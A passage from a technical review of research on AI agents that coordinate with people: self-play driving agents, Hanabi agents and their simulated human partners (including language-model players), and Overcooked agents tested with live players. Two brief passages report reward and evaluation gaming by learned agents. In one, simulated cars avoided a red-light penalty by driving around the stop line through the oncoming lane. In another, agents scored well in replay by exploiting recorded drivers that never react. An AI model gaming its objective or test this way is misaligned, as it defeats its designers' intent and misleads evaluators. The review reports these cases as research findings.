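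*TerraZero* (2026) objects more broadly to human-regularised PPO, arguing that imitation ties agents to recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. Cornelisse and colleagues did not measure whether their agents lost novel behaviour this way. In one of their examples, the agent without an anchor threads through narrow gaps while the anchored one waits. Threading through gaps is a useful discovery only if human drivers can cope with it.

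### GIGAFLOW: tuned rewards instead of human data

By contrast, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no recorded driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. The agents in their system, GIGAFLOW, drove 1.6 billion kilometres in self-play, which took less than ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors.

The designers put human conventions into the reward by hand. Its nine terms cover reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving smoothly, following the lane, making progress, not reversing, stopping at red lights and not wasting time. The agents also observe the direction of each lane, so they don't have to guess which side of the road to use. The same policy handled both left-hand and right-hand traffic in the test scenes.

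GIGAFLOW keeps its agents from relying too much on their copies by making the copies behave differently. Each agent gets its own random weights for the parts of the reward and can't see the other agents' weights. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents are also sometimes blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. An agent that depended on a convention shared only with its copies would often crash in such traffic. The aim is for agents to cope with many kinds of drivers, including humans, without imitating any of them.

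The resulting policy beat specialized programs on three standard driving tests. On scenes from the Waymo dataset, it collided in 187 of 44,097 cases, or 0.4%. After reviewing all the collisions, the researchers blamed the agent for five. The other cars followed recorded paths but adjusted their speed to the traffic, so these figures are not comparable with the replay results for spiced self-play. In simulated traffic made up entirely of cautious copies of the policy, an agent drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

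Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show that agents can learn to drive well in simulation without human recordings. Their agents also scored 0.62 for realism, higher than several imitation models, although this score can't safely be compared with those above because the setups differ. People still had to decide what good driving is and express it as rewards, and the researchers tested the agents only in simulation.

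Small gaps in hand-written rewards can matter a great deal. Sisask and colleagues used a similar reward, which penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. On the official test routes of the driving simulator CARLA, their agents scored about 30 points out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. This suggests that the approach is hard to repeat, but it does not refute the GIGAFLOW results, because Sisask and colleagues used networks a tenth of the size, a different map and far less practice.

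Some conventions are also hard to write down. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way at a line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives another reason to supplement plain self-play, reporting that driving policies trained this way with standard rewards adapt too closely to their training partners and fail among other kinds of traffic.

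Human data also has practical limits, because the people in a recording follow local habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts agents to a new city through self-play on that city's maps, without recordings from there. Some recent work still uses no human driving data at all, such as *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together with separate rewards for each.

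### Drivers who do not react

Because recorded drivers can't react, replay can make an agent look more dangerous than it is. If the agent merges a second earlier than the original driver did, a real person behind it would probably slow down, but the recorded car drives into it. Replay can also hide faults. An agent that hesitates at a junction might confuse other drivers and lead them to go out of turn, but recorded cars move as they originally did.

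An agent can even do well in replay by learning that other drivers never react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents among recorded traffic. These agents had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay scenes, fewer than any spiced agent, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes when driving among copies of themselves. The agent with the lowest collision rate in replay therefore wouldn't necessarily drive best among people.

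Cornelisse and colleagues also ran tests with cars that react, controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The table compares the two kinds of traffic on the 200 test scenes where the agent's path crossed other paths most often. The margins of error are about 0.4 points for collisions and 0.6 for successes.

| Human driving behind the anchor | At-fault collisions in replay | At-fault collisions in reactive traffic | Successes in replay | Successes in reactive traffic |
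|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

The anchor's benefit is smaller in reactive traffic. With 30 minutes of data, it reduced at-fault collisions by 1.0 point, compared with 2.3 in replayed traffic, and with 3 hours by only 0.2. Of the four anchors, only the one based on 30 hours of data raised the success rate. Some of the advantage in replay may come from handling cars that never give way. But the reactive cars don't drive like real people either, since they follow the centre of their lane and adjust only their speed.

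Anchored agents could provide more realistic traffic for such tests. Chang and colleagues used theirs as traffic to evaluate dozens of driving programs and compared the scores with those from replay. The replay scores agreed less with these scores than with those from tests that used an imitation model as traffic. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that their agents react more, but less humanlike traffic could also lower the agreement.

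Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only driving on real roads can truly show whether an agent is compatible with people. As a step towards that, they suggest letting people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

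## Tests with simulated human partners in Hanabi

Researchers have built simulated human partners, or human proxies, for Hanabi, the card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Unlike recorded drivers, these proxies can respond to an agent. All players share one score, so skillful play doesn't help an agent if its partner can't follow it.

### The rules and one ambiguous hint

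Hanabi's deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses up a token and must point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card restores a token. If a played card doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses a life. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Some shuffles make 25 impossible.

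The hint tokens run out long before players can learn the colour and number of every card. In the human games that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, players knew on average less than one of these two facts about a card when they played it, and used conventions to infer the rest.

Suppose the red 1 is on the table and no other red card is visible. Ben has received no hints, and Ann tells him that his newest card and his middle card are red. Many players on the website hanab.live follow a published system called the H-Group conventions, in which a hint that touches several previously unhinted cards is about only one of them. If Ben's oldest card isn't among them, the hint is about the newest card it touches, and he should play that card. Ann therefore gives this hint when his newest card is the red 2.

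Another pair could just as well agree to play the older of the two cards. Under that convention, Ben plays his middle card. If it is the red 4, the team loses a life and one of its two red 4s. Taken literally, the hint means only that both cards are red. Ben can't see nine of the ten red cards, and two of those nine are 2s, so each card has a 22% chance of being playable.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) used this kind of calculation in *The Convention Gap* to measure how much people rely on conventions. For 9,017 plays by people on hanab.live, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards. The plays failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated. Some of this gap may not come from agreed rules, because a partner who tends to give hints about playable cards would also produce one.

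### Search with a human anchor

Agents that play with copies of themselves have almost mastered Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues cite an average score of 24.61 for SPARTA, a search method that starts from a policy, called the blueprint, that both players know. Before each move, the searching player works out which hands it could be holding, ruling out any that would have led its partner to act differently under the blueprint. It then simulates the rest of the game many times for each legal move, with everyone following the blueprint after that move, and picks the move with the highest average score.

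Jacob and colleagues used a cloned human policy as the blueprint. They trained it on 235,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. Real players sometimes make moves that the clone never would, and SPARTA would then rule out every possible hand, so they trained a second network to guess the hidden cards. They also added the penalty for departing from human play, so the program chooses moves by the formula given earlier, where Q(a) is the expected number of points still to come.

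The table shows how often the program's top choice matched a person's move and how many points two copies of the program scored together. The copies pick moves at random according to the program's probabilities in the third column and always take the most probable move in the last.

| Anchor weight λ | Human moves predicted | Score, random choice | Score, most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
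| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 10 | About 64% | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At a weight of 10, search adds several points and predicts people as well as the clone does. With a weight this large, a move that loses one point keeps 90% of its odds, but a move that throws away a 20-point game keeps only 14%. Jacob and colleagues found that search was especially good at preventing games in which the team lost all its lives.

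The anchored program also beat the unanchored one in this experiment. Each copy searches as if its partner followed the clone, but without an anchor the partner plays differently. A small penalty keeps both copies close enough to the clone for that assumption to hold. The second network also predicts hands less reliably when the play becomes unfamiliar.

The original SPARTA is a better baseline for measuring how much the anchor weakens play. It calculates the possible hands exactly, and only one player searches. It scored 23.49 without an anchor, 1.5 points more than the program at a weight of 10. The self-play record is another 1.1 points higher. Jacob and colleagues didn't test whether the anchored program scored better with people or with separately trained partners.

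### How the challenge built its human proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to test Hanabi agents with simulated human partners. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all by players who used the H-Group conventions. People averaged 23.09 points in the two-player games.

For each number of players, they cloned two policies and then improved them by self-play. They used the human-regularised PPO that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used for driving, with the penalty KL(τ || π), but also started each Hanabi agent from its clone's parameters. The penalty's weight was 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other.

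The finished two-player proxies scored 22.55 and 22.97 with copies of themselves, 3.0 and 4.0 points more than the clones. Most of the improvement probably came from avoiding scores of zero, which the clones got in 11% and 18% of their games and the proxies in at most 0.1%. With three players, the clones scored zero in most games, and self-play added about 14 to 16 points.

The proxies became slightly worse at predicting human moves. Both two-player proxies matched 63% of the moves in unseen games, compared with an average of 67% for the clones. They gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played. In one game that Dizdarević and colleagues annotated move by move, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions 88% of the time. Many of the mistakes came from applying a convention in the wrong situation, as people also do.

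### How strong the penalty has to be

To measure the penalty's effect, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new two-player clone, then trained eight copies of it by self-play for 20 billion steps each, using a different penalty weight for each copy. The table shows the results of 5,000 self-play games and the accuracy on unseen human games.

| Penalty weight | Games with a perfect 25 | Games with a score of 0 | Human moves predicted |
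|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 27.0% | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 32.0% | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 36.4% | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 31.3% | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 25.6% | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 23.3% | 113 | 66.8% |

Every agent scored higher in self-play than the clone, which averaged 19.53. But the agents with weights of 0 and 0.01 did badly when paired with the clone. They had started as exact copies of it, but this didn't keep them compatible with human play. Agents with weights of 0.08 or more worked well with the clone and with each other.

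The anchor didn't weaken self-play here. The highest average self-play score, 23.42, came at a weight of 0.13, and scores were lower at both extremes. However, the agent without a penalty may be weaker than unconstrained self-play allows, since leading self-play agents average about 24. It probably lost its human conventions without finding equally good ones. With the training settings used for the proxies, removing the penalty made self-play scores collapse at first and recover only slowly.

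### Results with the proxies

Entrants in the challenge may use 1,858 two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues set aside 858 of these to check progress during training. Their agents then play 1,000 games with the proxies, which run on the organizers' servers so that nobody can train against them. The table shows the two-player results published in 2025.

| Method | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
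|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a cloned model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| *Outside the data limit:* | | | |
| Human proxies | About 100,000 | 22.76 | 23 |
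| Best response to a cloned model | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents and their earlier versions. Ordinary self-play loses more than half the available points with an unfamiliar partner. Mean scores were low partly because some games ended in zero. Other-Play had a median score of 19 but a mean of 13.91, so it usually coordinated well but sometimes failed completely.

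Accuracy at predicting human moves was a poor guide to scoring well with simulated human partners. The small clone predicted 46% of human moves and scored 2.12, while the best response trained with that clone predicted only 25% and scored 19.41. It had learned to work with a human-like partner without playing like one. Its high score also shows that a best response can play well even if it was trained with a rough model of people, whose errors can mislead it. Hu and colleagues proposed a penalty as a remedy for this, but that version was tested with live players and not in the challenge.

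This order did not hold with three players, where self-play with a human anchor averaged 14.03 and the best response averaged 11.89. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test. They tested only one trained agent for most methods, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### How two methods avoid arbitrary conventions

Other-Play and off-belief learning use no human data. Both are designed to keep an agent from adopting conventions that an unfamiliar partner would have no reason to expect.

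Other-Play uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the method randomly swaps them for one of the two players during training. If an agent uses a "red" hint to mean "discard your first card", its partner may receive the hint as "blue", so the code brings no reward.

The same idea solves the lever game described earlier. The method shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers for the partner, so two players who each pick one of them rarely match. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, so players who both choose it are rewarded every time.

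Swapping colours doesn't help with Ann's hint to Ben, however, because "play the newer card" and "play the older card" remain different conventions whatever the colour is called. A card's age affects the game, so the two positions are not interchangeable. Two Other-Play agents could still settle on different rules.

Off-belief learning controls what an agent may infer from past actions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes how it trains a series of agents, called levels. The level-1 agent learns as if all past actions had come from a player who chose at random. At each training step, the method draws a hand that is plausible under this assumption and estimates how many points each move would earn with that hand if the policy being trained chose all future moves.

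As a level-1 agent, Ben takes only the literal information from Ann's hint. Each of his two red cards has a 22% chance of being playable, so he waits for more hints. A private code can't develop because the receiver never treats the sender's choice of hint as a clue.

The level-2 agent learns as if the past actions had come from a level-1 agent, the level-3 agent as if they had come from a level-2 agent, and so on. A level-1 agent benefits from giving hints about cards that its partner can soon play, so a level-2 agent can treat a hint as evidence that the card is playable. This lets conventions develop from sensible literal play rather than from chance events early in training.

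Fukushima and Puphal found that this process leads to one of the main human conventions. Playing a card immediately after a colour hint makes up 18% of plays at level 1 and 40% at level 5. Based on the literal information alone, 41% of these plays should fail at level 5, but only 0.8% do. People outperform the literal prediction by almost the same margin. This similarity may explain why the level-4 agent in the challenge did so well with proxies it had never played with.

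The method also weakens play only slightly. The level-5 agent averaged 24.16 with a copy of itself, less than half a point below the SPARTA record. But none of the levels learned the finesse, a move in which experienced people hint at one card to get another played. In one version, a player receives a colour hint about one card and immediately plays another that has received no hints. If hints are taken literally, such plays should fail 70% of the time, but people failed in only 6% of 193 cases. The level-5 agent, trained without human data, rarely tried these plays and so missed effective strategies.

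A simpler approach is to train agents with ordinary self-play but reward them strongly for varying their actions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that this approach gives the best Hanabi scores between agents from separate training runs. These scores don't show how well the agents would play with people, who have their own conventions.

### Why a weak anchor hurts

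The same method produced the proxies and the entrant called "self-play with a human anchor". The entrant's penalty weight was 0.25, between those of the two proxies, and it trained for twice as many steps. But it scored 12.76 with the proxies, while the proxies scored 22.76 with one another. The main difference was that the entrant's anchor learned from about a hundredth as many games. The networks and some training settings also differed.

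A clone trained on too few games may not capture the convention people follow, and self-play may then converge on the wrong one, as with seeding. Where the clone assigns high probability to the wrong move, the penalty pulls the agent away from the human convention. A best response can partly avoid this problem because it doesn't have to copy its partner's mistakes.

Fukushima and Puphal trained a small clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public games and showed which conventions it loses. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level-5 off-belief agent. It had learned the common convention of playing the newest card right after a colour hint. But when a colour hint had touched a different card, it did no better than predicted from the literal information, whereas people beat that prediction by 61 percentage points.

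The cause was probably that these situations are rare. For example, less than 2% of plays in the public games are of cards that no hint has touched. A second clone, trained on the same number of games played by the level-5 agent, kept most of that agent's conventions, so the clone's design was not the main problem. How often situations occur may also explain why half an hour of driving was enough for a useful anchor in traffic, since drivers keep to a lane and follow other cars almost all the time.

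### Whether the test favours some agents

Dizdarević and colleagues made the proxies by self-play with a human anchor, so their test might favour agents made the same way. Such agents could share habits with the proxies that come from the training method rather than from people. There was no sign of this in the results under the data limit, where the anchored agent came fifth of the seven methods in the table, behind three that used no human data.

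The score of 22.59 for the best response built on the full dataset is more doubtful, because its practice partner was cloned from the same games the proxies learned from. The result shows that a best response can work very well when its model closely matches the test partner. The match would be less close with people whose games weren't in the dataset.

The test may also favour agents trained without human data. If the proxies lost some of the rarer human conventions, as the small clone did, a partner that doesn't know these conventions will seem more compatible with humans than it is. Off-belief learning could benefit from this. However, Fukushima and Puphal measured their own small clones, not the challenge's proxies, and found that clones keep more conventions when they learn from more games. The proxies learned from over 100,000 games, which may have been enough to keep the rarer conventions.

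The proxies also represent an unusual group of players. The players in their training data had learned a written system and averaged 23.09 points, while those on Board Game Arena averaged 15.88. An agent that does well with the proxies might confuse a casual player. Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need to be tested with people.

### Language models as Hanabi partners

A language model's training text may include Hanabi conventions even if nobody trained the model to play. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, in 100 games. Given the rules and the state of the game, it averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions raised the average to 9.91. The median score was 0 in both cases, so the model lost at least half of its games outright.

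With three players, it averaged 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it, the best three-player result under the data limit. The researchers' published prompt for this version swaps the numbers of hint tokens and lives in one place, which may have hurt the model's performance.

Language models score higher in other tests, but under easier conditions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play with copies of themselves in teams of two to five, and a team that lost all its lives kept the points it had scored. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in the two-player game, but the scoring alone doesn't explain the difference from 5.43, because its partner was also a copy of itself.

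Ramesh and colleagues also placed one copy of Grok-3-mini in teams of the weaker o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between teams made up of only one of the models, whereas agents trained by self-play often fail completely with partners they did not train with. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, which may give them some shared conventions. The test covered only one pair of models, and newer models have since overtaken both.

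*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a reduced version of Hanabi and found that newer ones still make incompatible assumptions. Most failures came from conventions that only one player was following. In a common case, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, while the player giving it did not.

A smaller game shows the problem more clearly. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell Bob which. Both get 10 points if Bob names the right animal and lose 10 if he names the wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Without an agreed code, Bob can only guess what the light means, and the average score is 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

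Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, described either code as arbitrary but still switched the light on for a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for a dog. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction applies the idea behind Other-Play without any training. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played, because they kept choosing the safe option.

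## Experiments in Overcooked with agents trained on a human model

In the Hanabi challenge, every agent played only with simulated people. Carroll and colleagues tested their agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, first with a simulated person, called a human proxy, and then with 60 live players. Their main agent was trained as a best response to a human model, with no penalty for departing from human play.

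### The game and its five kitchens

Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, no matter how the cooks divide the work. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. A test game lasts 400 steps, which is about a minute for a human player.

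| Layout | Kitchen | Main difficulty | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with a single pot | Not bumping into each other | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas, each better placed for different jobs | Dividing the work well | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | A small ring-shaped path | Getting past each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, neither sufficient for making and serving soup | Handing things over | 12 |
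| Counter Circuit | A larger ring around a long counter | Seeing that onions can go over the counter | 15 |

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) notes that a team can score in Asymmetric Advantages without cooperating, because each cook can make and serve soup alone. Teams still do better when they cooperate. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the distances in this kitchen, the person should fetch the onion and the agent should serve the soup, but the person will probably reach for a dish. An agent that expects the person to play optimally also goes for a dish, so neither of them fetches the onion.

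### Two clones from one set of recordings

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing for about 1,200 steps per layout. They dropped games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. They randomly split each layout's remaining games in half and trained a clone on each half. The agent trained with one clone and played with the other, the human proxy, only in tests.

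With so few games, the researchers trained the clones on 64 hand-chosen features, such as the distance and direction to the nearest onion, rather than on the full picture of the kitchen. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, clones paired with themselves scored well below human pairs. In the other three layouts, most clones matched an average person.

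The researchers trained the agent with PPO, also used for the driving agents. On most layouts, training with the clone from the start went badly, because a competent clone earned points by itself and the agent never learned to cook. On those layouts, the agent therefore began in self-play, and the clone gradually took over as its partner. In Coordination Ring, the agent played only with itself for the first 2 million steps and only with the clone after 6 million. The agent thus learned the skills first and the human habits later, the reverse of seeding. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone, the agent trained with the clone throughout.

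Two comparison agents used no human data. One came from ordinary self-play and the other from population-based training, in which three networks trained together and an altered copy of the best one repeatedly replaced the worst. The researchers also tested the training clone as an agent. The "gold standard" was the agent they trained with the test proxy itself.

### Results with the simulated partner

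Both agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but far lower when paired with the proxy. With the proxy, they struggled to match even the clone, which only imitates people. The human-aware agent, which is the best response to the clone, did better than both of these agents and came closer to the gold standard. The remaining gap comes from differences between the clone it trained with and the proxy it was tested with.

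In two layouts, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, the cooks have different jobs, and results depended heavily on which side the agent started from. On one side of Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the proxy even outscored two copies of the self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy's job there was hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" also repeats the comparison on two layouts with a program that plans instead of learning. The program works out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, carries out the first step, and plans again after observing what its partner did. Paired with a copy of itself, this planner scored higher than the self-play agent. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with the proxy, largely because it relied on its partner to move at full speed, which people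 don't do. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did much better.

Although a slightly wrong model was useful for reinforcement learning, it could make planning fail. A planner that used the training clone as its model often got stuck in a loop with the proxy until the game ended. The researchers had made the clones always take their most probable action to keep the computation manageable, so nothing broke the loop.

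### Sixty live players

For the live experiment, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person played all five layouts in a fixed order with only one of the three trained agents (a between-subjects design).

The human-aware agent scored higher than both comparison agents in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect on scores in an analysis of variance (F(2,224) = 6.49), which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the agents were equally good, an F this high would occur in about 2 of 1,000 such experiments. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent significantly outscored both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

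The effect was modest, though. By the same figures, the type of agent accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores left after allowing for the layout and the player's position. The test also counted games rather than people, as the 224 shows, although each person played up to five. Games played by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 of a possible 300, spread fairly evenly over the three agents. In some, the player did nothing or the game was cut short. In others, the player seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. When these games are included, F falls to 4.10 and the advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the overall test on all the data, but an F of 4.10 with 250 degrees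 of freedom corresponds to a p of about .018.

A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues remarked that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly separated in only two layouts. Another reviewer noted that people may improve with practice if the layouts always come in the same order. All the agents faced the same order, so practice can't explain the human-aware agent's lead, but it makes comparisons between layouts less reliable. Later studies often let each participant play with every agent. In the 2025 Overcooked paper *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, for instance, 40 people each played six rounds with different agents in random order, so a skilled player raised the scores of all the agents alike.

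### Why the advantage shrank

Carroll and colleagues' main explanation is that people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup always steps right and then down to deliver it, even when somebody is standing in the way and going down first would work. A person learns to move aside after a few collisions, but the proxy never does. Adaptation helps the self-play agents most, because their habits are the ones people have to get used to.

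The simulated test also gave the human-aware agent an advantage. The clone it trained with and the human proxy it was tested with had the same network design and hand-chosen features, and both learned from the same group of players. The clone was therefore probably more like the proxy than like a live person. The live experiment also used earlier versions of the agents, since the researchers later improved the training settings and reran only the simulations.

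The quality of the clone seems to explain much of the difference between layouts. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one side of Asymmetric Advantages, where both the clone and the training were good, the human-aware agent paired with a person outscored two people playing together. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a poor model of people, and the agent lost most of its advantage.

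A 400-step test also leaves little time to adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a 2025 study of a modified Overcooked, used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to see how well teams adapt within a game. In a game that long, people might learn to work around a self-play agent's habits, or tire of doing so.

### What the agents did differently

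Carroll and colleagues watched the games for differences in behaviour, and present their observations as speculation rather than measurement. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people use both. An agent would wait for a person to serve the soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

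In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on players moving in one direction around the ring for each part of the task. People did not follow this convention, so they collided with the agents until the person gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to fetch a soup, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever way the person left free. It learned when to yield by training with the cloned partner, without a hand-written rule.

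As in the two-convention game, the human-aware agent could not take advantage of people's ability to learn, because its training partner never learned anything.

### How much strength did the agent give up?

Two self-play agents score more together than the human-aware agent does with a person. Much of that gap comes from the person's slower play rather than from making the agent compatible with people. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) report in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that people wait on about 55% of time steps because the game runs so fast, while a self-play agent never waits. In 400 steps, two self-play agents take 800 actions, while an agent and a person take about 580, even if the agent plays perfectly. Points don't rise exactly in proportion to actions, but training the agent can't make the person act faster.

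The gold-standard agent makes it possible to split the gap in the simulated test. Let S(x, y) be the average score of x with partner y. Let SP be the self-play agent, B the human-aware agent, G the gold standard and H the proxy. Then

S(SP, SP) − S(B, H) = [S(SP, SP) − S(G, H)] + [S(G, H) − S(B, H)].

The first bracket is mostly the drop in score from having a slow and fallible partner, since G has trained with exactly that partner. The second is the drop from having trained with an inexact model. The split is approximate because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy, as the odd result in Asymmetric Advantages shows. Nobody can make the same split for live players because there is no gold standard for them.

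Neither bracket shows whether the agent became worse at cooking. Testing that would require pairing the human-aware agent with a copy of itself and comparing the score with the self-play agent's, but the published results don't include this comparison. When both agents were paired with humans, which is the test that matters for working with people, the human data raised the score in three layouts and did not clearly lower it in the others.

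The experiments did not measure novelty either, and training with a human clone could reduce it. In the Counter Circuit layout, for example, passing onions over the counter saves a long walk, but only if the partner picks them up. If the clone ignores onions on the counter, an agent trained with it has no reason to put any there, even though a live player might immediately understand what to do.

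### Does the clone help only because it is noisy?

A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees more unusual situations and may become more robust, whether or not the clone resembles a person. If this fully explained the benefit of training with a clone, random disturbances could replace the human recordings.

Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but its agents failed with people in much the same way as self-play agents. That is weak evidence, since the population had only three networks of the same design. The planner is a better test because it replans at every step and so can handle unfamiliar situations, but it still did badly with the proxy until it had the right model of its partner.

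Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, come closer to testing the idea directly. They trained agents with a "noisily optimal" partner, which chooses each course of action with a probability proportional to exp(β · reward), so a higher β makes low-reward choices rarer. This is the exponential formula for a penalized agent whose anchor contains no information about people. In the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination layouts, agents trained with this partner tended to do poorly with a cloned human proxy. Agents trained with a clone did better than self-play agents in all three layouts.

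Human mistakes are not independent, which may be why this kind of noise fails. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A noisily optimal model treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day. In recorded Overcooked games, people repeated the same poor move whenever they returned to the same situation. The noisy model predicted their actions no better than random guessing.

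Their alternative applies the randomness to whole policies. It gives each possible policy π a probability proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's average reward. A simulated partner draws one policy at the start of a game and keeps it throughout, including any odd habits it has. The method needs no human data as long as the designers know what people are trying to achieve. It predicted people's moves nearly as well as a clone did, and agents trained with such partners consistently did better than those trained with the noisy one. Their scores with the proxy approached those of agents trained on a clone.

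Random slips alone therefore do not explain the benefit, but consistent quirks can provide much of it without any human recordings. The comparison may understate their contribution, because the agents trained on a clone were tested with a partner made by the same method. However, the comparison took place entirely in simulation, and other kinds of noise might work better. *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* describes E3T, a method that trains an agent with a partner that acts at random part of the time and otherwise copies the agent. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next move, so E3T's performance doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

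Carroll and colleagues left open the possibility that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers did this and found that self-play across many kitchens carried over well to human partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, had already used varied artificial partners to train an agent that did better with people than one trained on a clone of human play.

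### Better human models from little data

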